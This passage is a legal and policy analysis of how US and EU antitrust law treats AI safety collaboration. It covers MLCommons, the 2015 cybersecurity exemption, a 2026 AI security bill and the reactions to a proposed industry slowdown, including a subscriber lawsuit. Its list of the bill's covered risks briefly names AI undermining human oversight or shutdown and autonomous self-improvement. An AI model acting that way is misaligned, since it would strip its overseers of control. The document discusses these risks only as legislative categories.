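At least one notified venture, MLCommons, works on AI safety, although its public notice never mentions safety. MLCommons is an association that runs standard tests, or benchmarks, for AI. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists Google, Facebook, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Baidu among its original parties. The parties planned to advance machine learning and its benefits to society, do joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning", publish the results, and do whatever else the board of directors might "from time to time approve".

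MLCommons was known for speed benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measures how fast AI hardware works, when it moved into safety. *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) announced Google's support for the move. In October 2023, MLCommons named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the first participants in its new AI safety working group. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the group produced AILuminate, a safety benchmark for language models, with technical experts from several competing companies.

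None of this led MLCommons to change its filed description. According to a Department of Justice notice, it reported some new and departing members but no change in planned activity on 2 November 2023, a week after Google's announcement. Notices published in August 2025 and March 2026 also show no change in planned activity.

This is probably legitimate. A safety benchmark is a way of measuring machine learning, so the 2020 wording already covered it. The same wording would cover a benchmark that developers used only to make their models more capable. A plaintiff would have a better argument against work that relied on the final phrase about the board. A judge could reasonably doubt that partners have disclosed an activity if they told the agencies only that their board might approve it. But the public notice is only a summary, and the confidential filing may be more precise.

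Membership could also matter, because the Act requires a venture to report new members to keep the limit on damages, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was an original party. A company that joins a working group would be wise to check that the venture has reported it to the agencies as a member.

Ventures in other risky technologies have addressed safety and commercial performance together. A 2018 Department of Justice notice describes a consortium on automated driving that hoped to "speed the development and ultimate consumer access to safe vehicles", partly by studying how such vehicles affect public safety. A 2022 notice from the department describes a group of energy companies that planned to test and model "performance degradation and fire potential" in a generic battery storage system.

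A capability exclusion would have split the battery project in two, because preventing fires is safety work and slowing degradation improves the product. The same test might measure both, and the Act did not require the partners to separate them. Studying a "generic" system also let the partners work on a common problem without necessarily revealing the details of any one company's product.

### The European exemption

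The EU's rule for joint research offers stronger protection but has a market-share limit that the American Act lacks. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) is a block exemption, so an agreement that meets its conditions is exempt from the prohibition in Article 101(1) without individual assessment. It came into force on 1 July 2023 and replaced a regulation that had applied since 2011, according to Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023). The regulation covers joint research and research that one party pays another to do.

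Its definition of research and development is much like the American one. It covers gaining know-how about products, technologies or processes through theoretical analysis, systematic study or experiment, as well as technical testing, production for demonstration and obtaining intellectual property rights. It likewise does not distinguish between safety and capability work.

Competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they make the agreement. During the research, the relevant market is the one for products that the results could improve or replace, according to Bristows' *The Research and Development Block Exemption (RDBE)*. For joint work on safer chatbots, that would presumably be the market for existing chatbots, where the leading developers' combined share is likely to exceed the limit. Smaller partners that qualify and exploit the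 results jointly keep the exemption for seven years even if their share grows. After that, they keep it while their share stays within the limit and for two calendar years after the year they first exceed it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*.

American agencies once used a different measure. Under their 2000 guidelines, the agencies presumed a research venture lawful if at least three independent rivals had the means and the incentive to do similar research. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, asks them to consider restoring this presumption. Felstead doubts that it would help the leading AI developers. A venture between two of them might still have three qualifying rivals, but a venture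 that included the whole industry would not. Both the American presumption and the European limit therefore become harder to satisfy as more developers join, which is a problem for safety work that is most useful when everyone takes part.

The EU regulation also penalizes some terms more heavily than others. An agreement that contains a "hardcore" restriction loses the exemption entirely. Hardcore restrictions include price fixing, most limits on output or sales, and bans on independent research in unrelated fields or, once the joint work is over, in the same field. If an agreement contains an "excluded" restriction, such as a promise not to challenge a partner's relevant patents after the research has ended, only that restriction loses the exemption.

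A pause would be a limit on output. If two small developers added one to an agreement on joint safety testing, they would lose the exemption for the testing as well. They could still argue for an individual exemption under Article 101(3), but Bristows considers this unlikely to succeed for an agreement with a hardcore restriction. Under the American Act, they would lose protection only for the pause.

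The EU also requires the partners to give one another access to the final results. Mondaq describes exceptions for partners who divide up the right to exploit the results and for research institutes that do not normally sell products. AI developers might want to restrict a dangerous result, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, to a few named people, but neither exception is designed for that.

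### Why general verbs last

The three research activities at the top of the American list have not changed since 1984. In 1993 Congress added production and related testing, and extended the item on exchanging research information to cover production information. In 2004 it added standards bodies. Congress made these changes to protect more kinds of business activity, not because new technology had made the original wording obsolete.

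A list of techniques would have been less useful over time. In 1984, much of the excitement in AI was about expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists. If Congress had protected "joint research on expert systems", the clause would now be nearly useless to companies that train language models. "Experimentation" and "systematic study" describe research on any subject. MLCommons got a similar benefit on a smaller scale by writing "measurement" instead of naming its speed tests.

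Even a general subject can become outdated for reasons that have little to do with technology. In November 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invited organisations to join an AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that it later dropped "Safety Institute" from the name to reflect broader goals. NIST also revised the scope of the research, citing a 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI. This was a government consortium rather than a venture under the Act, and its organisers chose to change direction. But a contract that had defined permitted work as "research within the AI Safety Institute Consortium" would have needed rewriting, which the wording "testing AI systems" would have avoided.

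A list of activities written in general verbs stays usable over time because it rules out very little. Almost any joint research fits the American list, so the law relies on its conduct exclusions to separate harmless ventures from harmful ones. Those exclusions have lasted too, since fixing a price or dividing a market means much the same in AI as it did in the car industry. The exclusion for agreements about production is the most open to criticism as outdated. Congress assumed that rivals who agree to make less of something are harming the public, and it made no exception for a product that might be dangerous to make.

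## Exemptions defined by purpose: the 2015 cybersecurity law and the 2026 AI security bill

The research-venture Act protects certain kinds of activity, so it treats an agreement to hold back a dangerous model much like an agreement to hold back a low-priced one. In 2015, Congress wanted competitors to warn one another about hackers, so it instead exempted certain exchanges from antitrust law if companies made them for cybersecurity purposes. The AI security bill of July 2026 copies this purpose-based definition, extends it to agreed delays and sets a stricter test for the companies' motives.

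### What the 2015 law protects

A company that detects an intrusion often learns something its competitors need to know, such as the address of the attacker's server. By 2014 some companies were keeping such information to themselves because their lawyers had warned that sharing it with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In a joint statement that year, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to Schnabel and Crane, enough uncertainty remained that companies still needed legislation. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 twenty months after the joint statement.

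Under the exemption, which Felstead reproduces, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat, as long as they do so "for cybersecurity purposes". The Act defines a cybersecurity purpose as protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. An action that only breaches a consumer's terms of service does not count.

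The exemption depends on what companies exchange as well as why they exchange it. A cyber threat indicator is, roughly, the technical information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a server that controls malicious software. A product's release date would not qualify. A judge can therefore reject many pretexts by looking at what the companies exchanged, without examining their purpose. A conduct exclusion also applies to everything the Act permits. It covers price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

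The exemption does not require cybersecurity to be the companies' only purpose, and it does not specify who must prove the purpose.

No well-known court decision depends on the exemption, likely because, as Schnabel and Crane concede, it may not have changed much about what was lawful. They think its main benefit was certainty. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act to 2035, so companies evidently value it. But the Act also protects them from other kinds of lawsuits over information sharing, so their support is weak evidence of the antitrust exemption's value.

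The 2015 law is therefore an encouraging but limited precedent. Most of what companies exchange under it, such as which server launched an attack, has little commercial value to a rival. AI developers who discuss the abilities of unreleased models, or when to release them, have much more to gain from misusing the exchange.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 law already covers relevant research, though he recommends an express exemption. Schnabel and Crane think the law does not cover the current risks. Whether it does probably depends on the risk. Under the law, developers could warn one another about thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because such theft is an attack on an information system. But a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen involves no such attack.

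### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, in September 2025. It then lapsed briefly during a government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). A stopgap law revived it until 30 January 2026, and MeriTalk reported that negotiators left a longer renewal out of that winter's defence bill. By November 2026 the Act had lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*). By then another stopgap had moved its expiry from the end of September to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act was still in force in the first week of December.

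Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. The delay has little to do with antitrust. Business groups are trying to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). A draft of a wider AI law, the Great American AI Act, would also renew and update the 2015 Act, according to LawAI.

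Exchanges made before a lapse keep their protection, but new ones made during a lapse do not have it. When the law lapses, a lawyer who has approved a weekly exchange with competitors must stop it or rely on ordinary antitrust law. Although the wording of the 2015 exemption is not outdated, companies can't rely on it when they plan, because its survival depends on unrelated political disputes.

These lapses could also cause a minor problem for the AI bill, which borrows its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 Act. A court would probably go on using the borrowed definitions after the Act expired, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing them out in full. The AI bill has no expiry date, so companies could rely on it for longer, but Congress would have no set time to revise the list of risks.

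### Six risks, eight verbs and no capability exclusion

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and could agree to delay or limit AI to reduce such a risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another computing power or engineers.

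A covered risk is the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised, trained, developed or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity that one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens US national security (a developer distils a model by training another on its outputs);
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
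- disrupt critical infrastructure, or cause people to lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or on national public health or safety;
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee it, control it or shut it down;
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above;
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

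Companies have a covered purpose if they aim to protect against, identify, evaluate, test, analyse, prevent, investigate or mitigate one of these risks. The bill therefore contains a topic list inside a purpose-based definition. Developers could not use it to protect joint work on preventing chatbots from encouraging self-harm or software from discriminating between job applicants. For that work, they would need to rely on ordinary antitrust law or the research-venture Act.

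The list makes some pretexts easy to reject, because a court can dismiss a project unconnected to any of the six risks. It also lets developers look for dangers that nobody has confirmed. Because a risk is a "potential" and the covered purposes include identifying and testing, two companies could test a model together without first knowing that it helps people make weapons.

But parts of the list are broad. The first item, for example, includes China's development of threatening AI. Two American companies could pool their research on more powerful models and argue that staying ahead of China protects the country against that risk. A judge might well answer that a better American model does not prevent China from building its own. An exclusion for capability work would settle the question without an argument about strategy, but the bill does not contain one.

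The item on autonomous improvement raises a similar difficulty. To learn whether a model can speed up AI research, researchers have to build good tests of that ability, and a developer can use the same tests to improve the ability. The bill would protect joint tests if the companies ran them to understand the danger, but whether the companies kept the protection would depend on what each one did with the results.

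Supporters may already expect more than the bill allows. A Google executive quoted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) welcomed the chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks as well as threats. A benchmark for dangerous knowledge of biology fits the covered purposes, but a general reliability benchmark fits only if the companies can connect it to one of the six risks. Engineers who began with the biology benchmark could easily drift into work on general reliability.

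### "Exclusive purpose" and who must prove it

The 2015 law requires a cybersecurity purpose but does not require it to be the only purpose. The AI bill requires an exclusive purpose, but it defines "exclusive" slightly more loosely than usual, allowing companies to have other purposes for "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action". The bill gives no percentage or example to show what counts as insubstantial.

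The wording resembles a federal tax regulation on charities, under which an organisation loses its exemption if more than an insubstantial part of its activities serves some other purpose. *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) concerned a related exemption. The Bureau educated the public about commercial fraud, but it also existed to help its members' businesses. The Supreme Court held that a single substantial purpose outside the exemption defeats it, however many qualifying purposes accompany it. If judges read the AI bill in the same way, developers would have to show that profit was a minor part of what they were doing, and not just that safety mattered more to them.

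The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defence. A company that raises it after being sued must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The plaintiff does not have to prove pretext. The companies hold the evidence of what their executives were thinking, so the bill requires them to produce it.

Because the exemption depends on purpose, an honest company may also have to go through much of a lawsuit before the exemption helps. Plaintiffs would ask for emails and minutes to dispute the company's account of its motives, and a judge may be reluctant to decide a question of motive without a trial.

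A company that receives information or help must also use it for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" that limit other uses. For example, it could let its safety team, but not its product planners, see a rival's test results. These conditions apply only to the recipient. If a developer shares a warning in good faith and its rival passes the warning to the sales department, the rival loses its exemption but the developer keeps its own.

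These controls are the bill's best protection against scope drift, because an outsider can check, without judging anyone's motives, whether a company set up restricted folders or trained its staff. Small developers will find the controls hardest to follow, since the same few engineers may work on both safety and products. The bill probably leaves them some room, because it requires companies to limit other uses rather than prevent them entirely.

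### A safety project that also saves money

Almost any joint project saves its participants something. Suppose two developers each spend $10 million a year testing whether their models would help someone make a biological weapon. If they build and run one set of tests together for $12 million, each saves $4 million. Does that saving mean they no longer have an exclusive purpose?

If a judge considers why the companies acted, the saving could count as a second, substantial purpose. A plaintiff would look for a message in which a finance director approved the project because it cut the testing budget by 40%. This reading would increase the companies' legal risk for saving money, which can't be what the sponsors intend.

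The definition supports a better reading because it concerns parts of the action. Every test in the project checks for a covered risk, and no part of the work exists only to save money. A charity that buys food in bulk to feed more people does not gain a second purpose by getting a discount. The developers would probably keep their exemption for the same reason.

They would have a weaker case if they rented a computing cluster for the tests and also trained commercial models on it. The training would serve another purpose, so they would have to argue that it was an insubstantial part of the project. A few idle hours at weekends might qualify as insubstantial, but a third of the cluster's time almost certainly would not. The result would be uncertain for amounts in between, and partners could disagree about them long before anyone sued. For example, a cautious developer would refuse any commercial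 use, while its partner might insist that 5% was allowed.

Agreed delays are harder to judge because they can't be divided into a safety part and a commercial part. Suppose the same developers agree to postpone their next models for six months while they repair a safeguard that fails to block questions about weapons. Each also puts off a large computing bill and keeps selling its current model without facing a better one from its rival. The same delay produces both the safety benefit and the commercial benefit, so a judge can only ask which one the executives wanted.

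The exemption could cover one agreement but not another with identical terms and effects. It would cover a delay if the executives talked mainly about the danger, but not if they talked at length about protecting their margins, even if the danger was just as real. Lawyers would quickly learn to advise their clients about what to write down, which would make internal records less useful as evidence of purpose, although the test depends on them.

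### What the bill requires for an agreed delay

The bill would let companies agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This goes much further than the 2015 law, which covers only information and assistance. It would protect a joint pause that courts might otherwise hold illegal under the per se rule.

Schnabel and Crane give examples of delays that could help the public. A recent executive order asked developers to give the US government 30 days to review new models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each could fall behind its competitors if it waited alone. They could also agree to release powerful models only to trusted partners at first, so that foreign developers had no comparable model to distil.

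Before a delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific covered risk and the scope of the proposed restriction. Having to state a safety reason before they act makes it harder for them to invent one later. If they name a weakness in a cyber safeguard and continue the delay after repairing it, the notice becomes evidence against them.

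The procedure has several gaps. Officials do not have to approve the delay, and the companies do not have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay and does not expressly require the companies to state its length, although "scope" may include it. Unlike the research-venture Act, the bill does not require the companies to send a new notice when their plans or membership change.

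The government must also keep the notice secret and may use it only to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. The secrecy is reasonable, because a notice could reveal an unrepaired weakness to the people most likely to exploit it. But customers and smaller rivals would see only that several companies had released nothing for six months. They could still sue and demand the companies' own records, but they would first have to suspect an agreement.

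### The price-fixing bar covers only one of the two exemptions

According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the legislation "explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts" and other unrelated anticompetitive conduct. The bill's text is narrower, because its bar on such conduct refers only to subsection (a)(1), which protects exchanges of information and assistance, and not to subsection (a)(2), which protects agreed delays.

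Most price agreements would still fail, because a minimum price is not normally a limit on release or use, and companies would struggle to prove that they agreed to it only to reduce a covered risk. The gap matters more for agreements to divide markets. Suppose two developers agree that one will offer its most capable hacking model only to banks and the other only to hospitals, so that fewer people can misuse either model. They would face a separate ban on dividing customers if they relied on the provision for information sharing, but not if they described the arrangement as a limit on deployment and proved its purpose.

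The sponsors may have had a practical reason to leave delays out. An agreed delay restricts output, and a joint refusal to supply risky customers looks like a boycott, so a bar on all such agreements could cancel the exemption it was meant to limit. But that does not explain why the sponsors omitted price-fixing and exchanges of prices, which Congress could prohibit in agreements to delay without preventing any useful pause.

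Even for information sharing, the AI bill's conduct exclusion is shorter than the 2015 law's, omitting customer lists and information about future competitive planning. Developers may need to compare suspicious accounts to detect distillation, and to discuss release plans if they want to coordinate a delay. As a result, only the purpose test and the internal controls would prevent them from using such information commercially.

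### How the text changed between May 2025 and July 2026

The Law Reform Institute, which drafts legislation, produced the earliest of three versions, a draft dated 30 May 2025 and called the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. Felstead quotes its main clause. The second version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered that June. Latta was also one of the four sponsors of the July bill.

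| | Institute's draft, May 2025 | Latta's amendment, June 2026 | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the main clause | A "frontier model risk" | Six listed risks | Six listed risks, reordered and reworded |
| Purpose | Preventing, investigating or mitigating the risk | Exclusive, measured by use of the information or assistance | Exclusive, measured by the action |
| Agreed delays | Main clause does not mention them | Protects exchanges made to coordinate a delay | Protects the agreement itself |
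| Who receives notice of a delay | Main clause requires no notice | Attorney General and FTC | Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
| When the government can obtain an injunction | Anticompetitive conduct that would be illegal without the exemption | Bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | Companies fail to prove their purpose, or the conduct is likely to increase covered risks overall |

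The Institute's main clause used a single term for the risk, so what it covered depended on how the draft defined that term. A general term can easily cover new dangers, but companies can just as easily interpret it too broadly. The later versions list six risks, which gives companies and judges more guidance, but Congress would have to amend the law to add a seventh.

The July bill added "distilled" to the risk involving foreign countries and moved that risk from fifth to first in the list. Latta's amendment had already covered distillation as a form of unauthorised access, if it benefited one of the four countries or created another covered risk. Under the new wording, companies would not have to show that the access was unauthorised. They could act together against a Chinese developer that collected a model's outputs through apparently legitimate customers, if the result significantly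 threatened national security.

The move also affected the item on autonomous improvement, which refers back to the risks listed before it. These included the foreign risk in July but not in June, so under the July text developers could act against self-improving AI because it might help a foreign country to steal or weaponise a model. However, they would need to point to a "substantial" risk, where the June text required only a "reasonable" one.

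The sponsors dropped "national economic security" from the item on critical infrastructure. Under the June text, companies could have justified a joint restriction by its effect on the economy. That would have been an easy pretext, because almost any commercial setback has some economic effect. The July text still contains the word "security" without any adjective, so a lawyer could argue that it covers economic harm, but a judge who compared the two versions would have good reason to reject that argument.

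Removing the FTC leaves only the Justice Department to receive notices and seek the special injunction. Companies would deal with fewer officials in an emergency, and fewer people would see sensitive information. But nobody outside the department would review a notice. If the department's leaders approved of a delay for political reasons, or were too busy to examine it, the FTC would have no notice to act on.

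The two 2026 versions also treat agreed delays differently. Latta's amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, but it did not clearly protect the resulting agreement, which is the part most likely to violate antitrust law. The July bill protects companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". This also explains why the sponsors had to redefine "exclusive purpose". Latta's version defined it by how companies used information, which is easier to check afterwards, but an agreement to delay may involve very little information.

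The 2015 Act's definition of "antitrust laws" includes state antitrust laws only if they are consistent with federal ones. In a smaller addition, the July bill treats state laws as consistent to the extent that they do not conflict with federal ones, which presumably protects companies more widely against claims under state law.

The most important change is to injunctions. Under the Institute's draft, the exemption would have protected companies from liability for what they had already done, but the agencies could still have asked a court to stop conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption. Under Latta's amendment, companies would have lost the exemption if either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. Companies could hardly have relied on that exemption, because an official's decision might also have exposed them to private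 lawsuits.

Under the July bill, the government must prove its case in court. If the companies prove their purpose, the Attorney General can stop them only by showing that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. This safety test gives companies much more certainty than the June text, but it removes the government's power to stop an honest agreement for harming competition.

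### Are the safeguards enough?

Schnabel and Crane think so. They developed the 2025 draft through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, so they are not neutral. They argue that the safeguards work together. Companies must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose, control how they use what they receive, and notify the Justice Department before any delay. The department can go to court if a delay makes the risks worse. Coordination that goes beyond a good-faith effort to reduce a covered risk remains subject to every existing penalty. They conclude that abuse for anticompetitive ends would be "highly unlikely".

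This argument is persuasive about deliberate abuse. A cartel would have to write a false notice, keep its real motives out of its records for years and then convince a judge. It would face triple damages if it failed. A company that wanted to fix prices could find easier ways to hide it.

The argument is much weaker against sincere companies. The bill does not require anyone to weigh the benefit of a delay against its harm. Suppose the leading developers believe that a new model could help hackers, and they agree to postpone all such models for two years. The delay reduces the risk slightly, but hospitals and software companies lose tools that would have helped them find and repair their own weaknesses. The exemption holds unless the Attorney General can show that the overall risk has gone up. It holds even if a three-month delay or a better filter would have achieved the same result. The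 bill does not let plaintiffs defeat an exempt delay by proposing a less restrictive alternative, as they could under the rule of reason.

Sincerity is also common in this industry. Executives may sincerely believe in the danger and still be quicker to conclude that it exists when a pause would suit their companies. The purpose test separates honest people from liars, but it can't correct an honest judgement influenced by self-interest.

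Supporters could reply that Congress may put security before competition, and that the court in the engineers' case told industries to ask Congress for this kind of exemption. That is correct as law. They could add that a developer outside the agreement is free to release its own model, which limits how long the others can wait. This argument depends on how many developers can build a comparable model, and it is weakest when all of them join.

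A time limit would meet much of the objection. Congress could end each exemption after, say, 90 days unless the companies sent a new notice explaining why they still needed the delay. It could also require them to show that a narrower restriction would not work. Neither condition would require a judge to determine executives' motives.

Company lawyers may instead complain that the bill protects too little. Schnabel and Crane want researchers to be able to contact their counterparts quickly, without a long legal review. The bill would probably achieve this for an ordinary warning about a weakness, because the exchange is likely to be lawful anyway and few people would sue over it. An agreed delay carries much more legal risk, and to be protected the companies would have to persuade a judge, perhaps years later, that commercial advantage had played almost no part in their decision.

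### Where the bill stands

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 July 2026 as S. 5105. Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored the House version, H.R. 9914. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republicans and four Democrats as co-sponsors of H.R. 9914. The Senate sent its version to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). The bill has not become law.

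The AI security bill's sponsors have also tried a faster route. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a short provision inside it has a better chance of passing than a separate bill. Supporters of the 2015 cybersecurity law are relying on the same bill for their ten-year renewal, which negotiators left out of the previous year's version.

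## How US officials, plaintiffs and antitrust experts received the safety purpose in 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC, like Congress, can write a scope clause for AI safety collaboration. For 24 years, competitors could consult the agencies' general guidelines to learn roughly which kinds of collaboration the agencies would tolerate. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, so AI companies had no current general guidance to rely on when they began asking openly in 2026 for permission to coordinate on safety.

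### The inquiry into new guidelines

In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. He wants the guidelines to state when a judge should assess an agreement to pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. The scope of that protection would presumably depend on how the companies designed the pause.

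The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation proposed restoring the presumption for research ventures with at least three independent rivals. That test depends on the number of rivals rather than the venture's purpose, so officials could apply it without deciding what counts as safety.

The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, and in November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

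### The case for a joint pause

By June 2026 the most contested kind of joint work was an agreement to slow AI development. The Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point, but the company expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

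Felstead argues that such a pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and safeguards do not seem to be keeping up. A company that pauses alone achieves little, and Anthropic thought that doing so would only change which company was in front. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow.

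Anthropic therefore wanted developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes. These terms make a pause more likely to hold, but they also give a plaintiff proof of an agreement between competitors. A vague understanding would be easier to abandon but harder to prove in court, so a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to choose it.

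Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never bought anything from the developers. This distinction from the engineers' case is weaker than it first appears, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. Felstead does not predict that developers would win. He thinks their lawyers would have good reason to advise against a pause even if some safety agreements could survive a trial, because the trial might take years and federal officials could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

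### Amodei's request and the official replies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised its plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

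Coordination between companies raised the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

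As a scope clause, that phrase combines a broad purpose, safety, with only one kind of activity, conversation. Read literally, it would let companies discuss whether to slow down but would not protect an agreement to do so. Latta's June 2026 amendment had much the same gap.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

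Altman and Amodei could both be right. Existing law probably allows rivals to test models together or warn each other about attacks, and Miller likewise sees more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. An agreement to delay model releases is much riskier legally. Altman was describing work that would give people confidence in the companies' safety, which could include either kind of cooperation.

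FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded at Georgetown University on 15 September, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. The Associated Press reported that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

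Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies could "stop any time", according to WOAI's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). This answers the request for a waiver, because a company needs no permission to stop alone, but it does not address the companies' argument that stopping alone would achieve little.

Bessent also told the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) presents this as a refusal to let the government act as a liability shield. But an antitrust exemption would not by itself provide that shield. Developers who agreed on a delay under one could still be liable if one of their models injured somebody.

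Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a blunter response from the administration, which accused the companies of trying to keep competitors out of their market. Law360 says the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" so that they could slow down together, whereas Amodei had called his waiver "narrow". The waiver might cover few subjects, but slowing the leading models would affect nearly every customer.

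The dispute also gave new significance to the senators' earlier attempt to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in mid-September.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed nationwide class action on behalf of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs allege that the companies broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to Stan.

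The plaintiffs' theory of harm is that subscribers pay for a service that competition keeps improving, so if the main rivals agree to improve it more slowly, subscribers get a worse service for the same price. The European Commission's case against the German carmakers also rested on limits to technical development and involved no price-fixing. The Commission did not have to prove that drivers had been harmed, but subscribers who want damages will have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without such an agreement.

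The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' support as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. Their complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

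If courts accept this reasoning, it will discourage companies from asking whether a plan is lawful, because asking creates evidence against them and makes them easier to sue. The July bill would reduce this problem for agreed delays, because the government could use a company's notice only to seek an injunction.

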